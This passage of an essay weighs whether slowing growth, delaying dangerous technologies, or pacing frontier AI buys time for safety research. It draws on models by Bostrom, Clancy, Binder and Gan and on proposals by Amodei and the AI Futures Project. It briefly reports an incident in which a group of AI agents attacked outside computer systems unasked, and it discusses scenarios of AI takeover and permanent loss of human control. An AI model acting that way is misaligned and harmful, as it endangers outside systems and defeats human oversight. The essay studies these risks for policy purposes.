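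Yudkowsky thought friendly AI would require a series of mathematical insights, each building on the last, so adding researchers would do little to speed it up. Unfriendly AI seemed easier to assemble from many separate pieces, so more researchers and more computers would bring it sooner. A richer world would have more of both, so he concluded that slower growth was good news because it left more time to work out friendly AI.

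Suppose that building dangerous AI takes a total of forty times this year's research effort, and that yearly effort grows with the economy. Building it then takes 24 years if the economy grows by 4% a year and 34 years if it grows by 1%. If a theory of safe AI takes thirty years of thinking that must be done in sequence, it arrives six years too late at 4% growth and about four years early at 1%.

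Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that growth also produces more money and more talented people for safety work. He answered that the rest of AI research gets them too, and can make better use of them. He asked whether a well-meaning person should pass up chances to speed up the world economy, but did not recommend trying to slow it.

One early reply, apparently by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, objected that the argument requires a long list of claims to all be true, and put the chance of that below 1%. Yudkowsky answered that splitting any event into enough steps can make it look impossible, even the moon landing. His point about long lists is fair, but this argument depends heavily on one claim, that safety work is harder to divide among many people than other AI research. A forum page, *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, points to an interview in which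 Christiano appears to reject that claim. If both kinds of research slow down equally, slower growth only postpones the result, as another reader of Yudkowsky noted.

In *On Progress and Prosperity* (2014), Christiano took a more neutral view of growth. He argued that if everything speeds up together, people mostly reach the same future sooner, so general progress matters for the very long run mainly when something important does not speed up with it.

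AI safety research has since become less like the chain of mathematics Yudkowsky expected. Much of it now consists of experiments on existing models, and researchers can run many of those at once. The experiments also need capable models. Ten extra years before such models existed would have helped much less than ten extra years afterwards, so the timing of a slowdown matters as well as its length.

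### Slowing only the dangerous part

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of changing the pace of all technology. In the pathogen example, halving the speed of all technology doubled the exposure when the defence was a vaccine. Delaying only the dangerous technique by five years, or developing the vaccine five years sooner, would halve the exposure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may well reduce risk more than any change in the overall pace of research.

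The main objection is that nobody can tell the two kinds of technology apart early enough. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes von Neumann's 1955 warning that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to "separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought secrecy about a military technology lasted perhaps five years, and that any division of science into useful and harmful subjects would break down within ten.

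Clancy replies that a few years could now be very valuable if advanced AI will soon change which dangers people can defend against. Von Neumann's estimate also applies better to some dangers than to others. Five years make little difference if a danger will last for centuries, but a great deal if a defence against it is six years away.

### Would it pay to slow down biology?

Clancy's report is mainly about whether faster science is still desirable when it may soon let many more people design deadly viruses. In the model, science makes people healthier and richer, but at some date it also suddenly raises the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe. Faster science brings forward both the benefits and the increase in risk.

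Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If civilization is sure to survive, new biological dangers would cancel out the benefits of science only if they raised the yearly risk of death by about 0.15 percentage points. At today's population, that is about 12 million extra deaths a year. The best forecasts Clancy could find, from the 2022 tournament described earlier, are far below this level. The result also holds under different assumptions about when the danger begins, how the population changes and how much science improves health.

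The forecasters did expect engineered diseases to become a serious danger. The table shows their median estimates of the chance that a single pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years.

| Kind of pathogen | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered | Specialists | 1.2% | 8% | 10% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
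| Not engineered | Specialists | 1% | 5% | 8% |

The specialists and superforecasters disagree far more about extinction, and this changes the answer. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, with the specialists' figures, speeding up science is expected to do more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Replacing only the extinction risk with the superforecasters' lower figure would raise that threshold to about 14,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters and therefore towards faster science.

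Someone who cares about humanity's whole future would value it at far more than 14,000 years, so even the lower forecasts don't settle the question for them. They need to know whether slower science would avoid the danger or only postpone it. Clancy describes one way it could avoid the danger. AI companies mostly work outside the universities, where most basic biology happens, so AI might produce defences against engineered viruses at a pace that doesn't depend on progress in biology. If those defences are fifteen years away whatever biologists do, delaying the dangerous discovery by five years means five fewer years of exposure, and speeding it up by five years adds as many. But if the defences have to come from biology itself, slowing the field delays them too.

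### How long is it worth waiting?

When people can choose the date of a risky invention, they can compare the danger that waiting removes with the danger it adds. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) makes this comparison for AI. If p is the chance that launching the AI causes an existential catastrophe, and δ is the yearly existential hazard from everything else, the chance of surviving both a wait of t years and the launch is:

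S = (1 − p)·e^(−δt)

Another year's wait is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in p, divided by 1 − p, is greater than δ.

Bostrom considers the question from the perspective of people alive today, who lose much more by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom supposes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it works. Launching it immediately then increases their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

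The next table applies both ways of counting to an AI with a 20% chance of catastrophe if someone launched it today. In this example, other dangers pose a hazard of 0.1% a year until a successful launch ends it. The calculations are illustrative and come from neither paper.

| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Best wait for humanity's survival | Chance of survival with that wait | Best wait for the life expectancy of people alive today |
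|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 years | 99% | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 29 years | 96% | 8 months |
| 1% | 79 years | 84% | None |
| 0.1% | None | 80% | None |

People who care mainly about humanity's survival should be willing to wait for decades if safety improves by even a few percent a year, because waiting carries a hazard of only 0.1% a year. But if safety hardly improves, waiting gains nothing. The best wait is longest when safety improves slowly but not negligibly, because fast improvement soon leaves little risk to remove. Bostrom finds the same pattern when counting the lives of existing people.

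In Bostrom's fuller model, the best strategy is often to develop AI quickly and then pause just before launching it. Researchers learn fastest in perhaps the first few months after they have the actual system to study, and still quickly for about a year after that. Later gains are slower, so the best pause usually lasts between some months and a few years. Speeding up the earlier stages can be worthwhile because it brings this period sooner. Bostrom also considers safety tests. The best plan then bases the launch date on the results, allowing an early launch if the system keeps passing and a longer delay if it repeatedly fails.

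In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the support for faster AI development in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's conclusions do depend on ignoring everyone not yet born. Bostrom had also planned to work out the timing that would minimize existential risk, but left that for future work that "might never get done".

Binder's model also shows why the wait that would be best for humanity may not happen. People who mainly value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity should. Better safety techniques might then lead them to launch sooner, which could offset some of the gain in safety.

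### Proposals to pace AI

The idea of buying time entered policy debate in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" AI that carries out AI research, according to the think tank IFP.

The head of one of those companies, Anthropic, made the case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that one or two extra years of work on making AI safe could greatly reduce the risk. The extra time would also let the public debate how to use the technology, and this kind of safety may depend on how much time passes.

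Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The second is an incident in 2026 in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Amodei fears that a similar group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

Under the plan, companies would first admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds proposals for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would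 suit it, and a leading AI company has an obvious interest in how any slowdown works. That interest is a reason to look closely at the details, but it isn't evidence about whether extra time would help.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four more detailed options:

- a temporary pause, with companies using all their computing power to serve customers
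- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research
- a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside experts judging whether companies stay below it

The group prefers the last option, though it compares the limit unfavourably with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One advantage is that the limit would slow companies most when their systems were most dangerous. Fixed shares of computing power would add most of the extra time early, when models were weaker and less useful for safety research.

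The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great difficulty telling safety research from research that makes AI more powerful, which illustrates von Neumann's point that useful and harmful techniques are hard to separate. It therefore proposes that companies publish the results of their required safety work. A company could still use the computing power meant for that work to improve its models, but its competitors would get the benefits for free.

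### What a year's delay could buy

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's example to calculate what such a delay might achieve. The calculation covers the period between the first AI that can do all software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period would last 18 months. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, which can come from existing AI models (state risk) or from the advance to a stronger one (transition risk).

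Safety research lowers both kinds of risk by the same percentage, and what researchers learn from weak models keeps protecting people from stronger ones. At the rate Gan assumes, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Delay reduces risk in this model mainly by giving researchers time to learn.

In Gan's main plan, a company stops improving its models for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development that would have taken half of it now takes an eighth, and the rest still goes to safety research.

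Even if research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes, the year of learning cuts later hazards about sevenfold, and research cuts them another sixteenfold by the end of the next 18 months. The plan then leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for development at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including all of it from the first two years. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the plan leaves a 2% risk. A version with only seven and a half months of learning leaves an 8% risk under the same assumption, and customers lose 4% of the five-year value.

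Waiting at the start adds little risk because the early models are not very dangerous. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Pausing for twelve months at the start and moving research computers to safety work cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and lessons from weak models go out of date. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to pause is just after month nine, but the risk then falls only to 27%.

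Slowing down can also raise the risk of catastrophe. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting AI development to about 8% of computing power raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies use older models for their research raises it by 16.8 points, because the extra time comes late, when the models are most dangerous. An early pause still lowers the risk by 4.7 points in this case, because companies return with more computers and pass through the dangerous levels faster. This reduction holds only if rapid progress doesn't make each advance more dangerous.

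The inputs are judgments. The AI Futures Project chose the 75% "for the sake of example", along with a 40% risk under careful regulation. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The 8% therefore follows largely from an assumption that safety research works well. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%.

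The analysis is more useful for showing that regulators would need to find out how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can keep the monthly risk below Gan's limit without delaying AI by more than a year. Gan's main plan works at 69% or above, and between those values it is unknown whether any plan would work. If research proved unproductive, a fixed schedule would keep to its dates but expose people to more danger, while a rule that limits risk would lead to much longer delays, reaching 52 months at a quarter of the assumed productivity.

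### Which safeguards would keep improving in a shrinking society?

The pacing proposals slow one dangerous activity while the rest of the economy continues to grow, whereas a falling population slows everything, including work on safety. If 90 of 100 researchers develop a dangerous technology and 10 work on safety, moving 45 from development to safety makes the technology take twice as long, with 55 people working on safety during that time instead of 10. By the time the technology arrives, the group has done eleven times as much safety work as it would have otherwise.

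If the number of researchers instead falls by half in both groups, the technology again takes twice as long, but only five people work on safety. Before it arrives, they do as much work as ten would have done in half the time. Society gains no extra protection and spends twice as long exposed to the dangers it already has.

Yudkowsky's argument could change this result. Suppose halving the number of researchers slows development of the dangerous technology to 59% of its previous speed, as in Kuruc's example of duplicated work. If safety research is harder to divide among people and slows only to 71%, researchers will have done 19% more of it by the time the technology arrives than they would have without the slowdown. If safety research slows to 50%, they will have done 16% less. Both effects are tiny compared with the elevenfold gain from moving people into safety work.

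Moral understanding and better institutions depend on population more than they seem to. Moral ideas, like scientific ones, come from people. If wisdom grows with the number of person-years lived, a population half the size takes twice as long to gain the same amount. It also takes twice as long to develop technology, so the smaller society is no wiser when it invents something dangerous.

The safeguards most likely to keep improving are those that depend on time passing. Rivals learn to trust each other by keeping agreements for many years, and regulators learn about slow side effects by watching for them. A treaty needs only a few hundred negotiators, and each year of peaceful inspections may strengthen it, whether the world has ten billion people or two billion. A smaller population could benefit if its technology advanced more slowly while these safeguards improved.

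Even these safeguards could suffer if the economy stopped growing. Readers of Yudkowsky's post warned that stagnation might make society more bitter, make governments less willing to cooperate, and tempt people to take technological risks to restart growth. They offered little evidence, and rapid growth did not prevent the Cold War. But governments with shrinking tax revenues and growing pension bills would at least find it harder to pay for inspectors, laboratories and vaccine stockpiles. The wealth effect described earlier would also weaken, because people would be poorer than with faster growth.

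People can start a pause when tests reveal a danger and end it when researchers have dealt with it, but they can't time population decline this way. Children born this year will not become researchers until around 2050, so today's birth rates can't slow an 18-month AI transition in the next few years. If the danger comes later, low birth rates may already have slowed protective research for decades, and people could not quickly reverse the decline when they needed more researchers.
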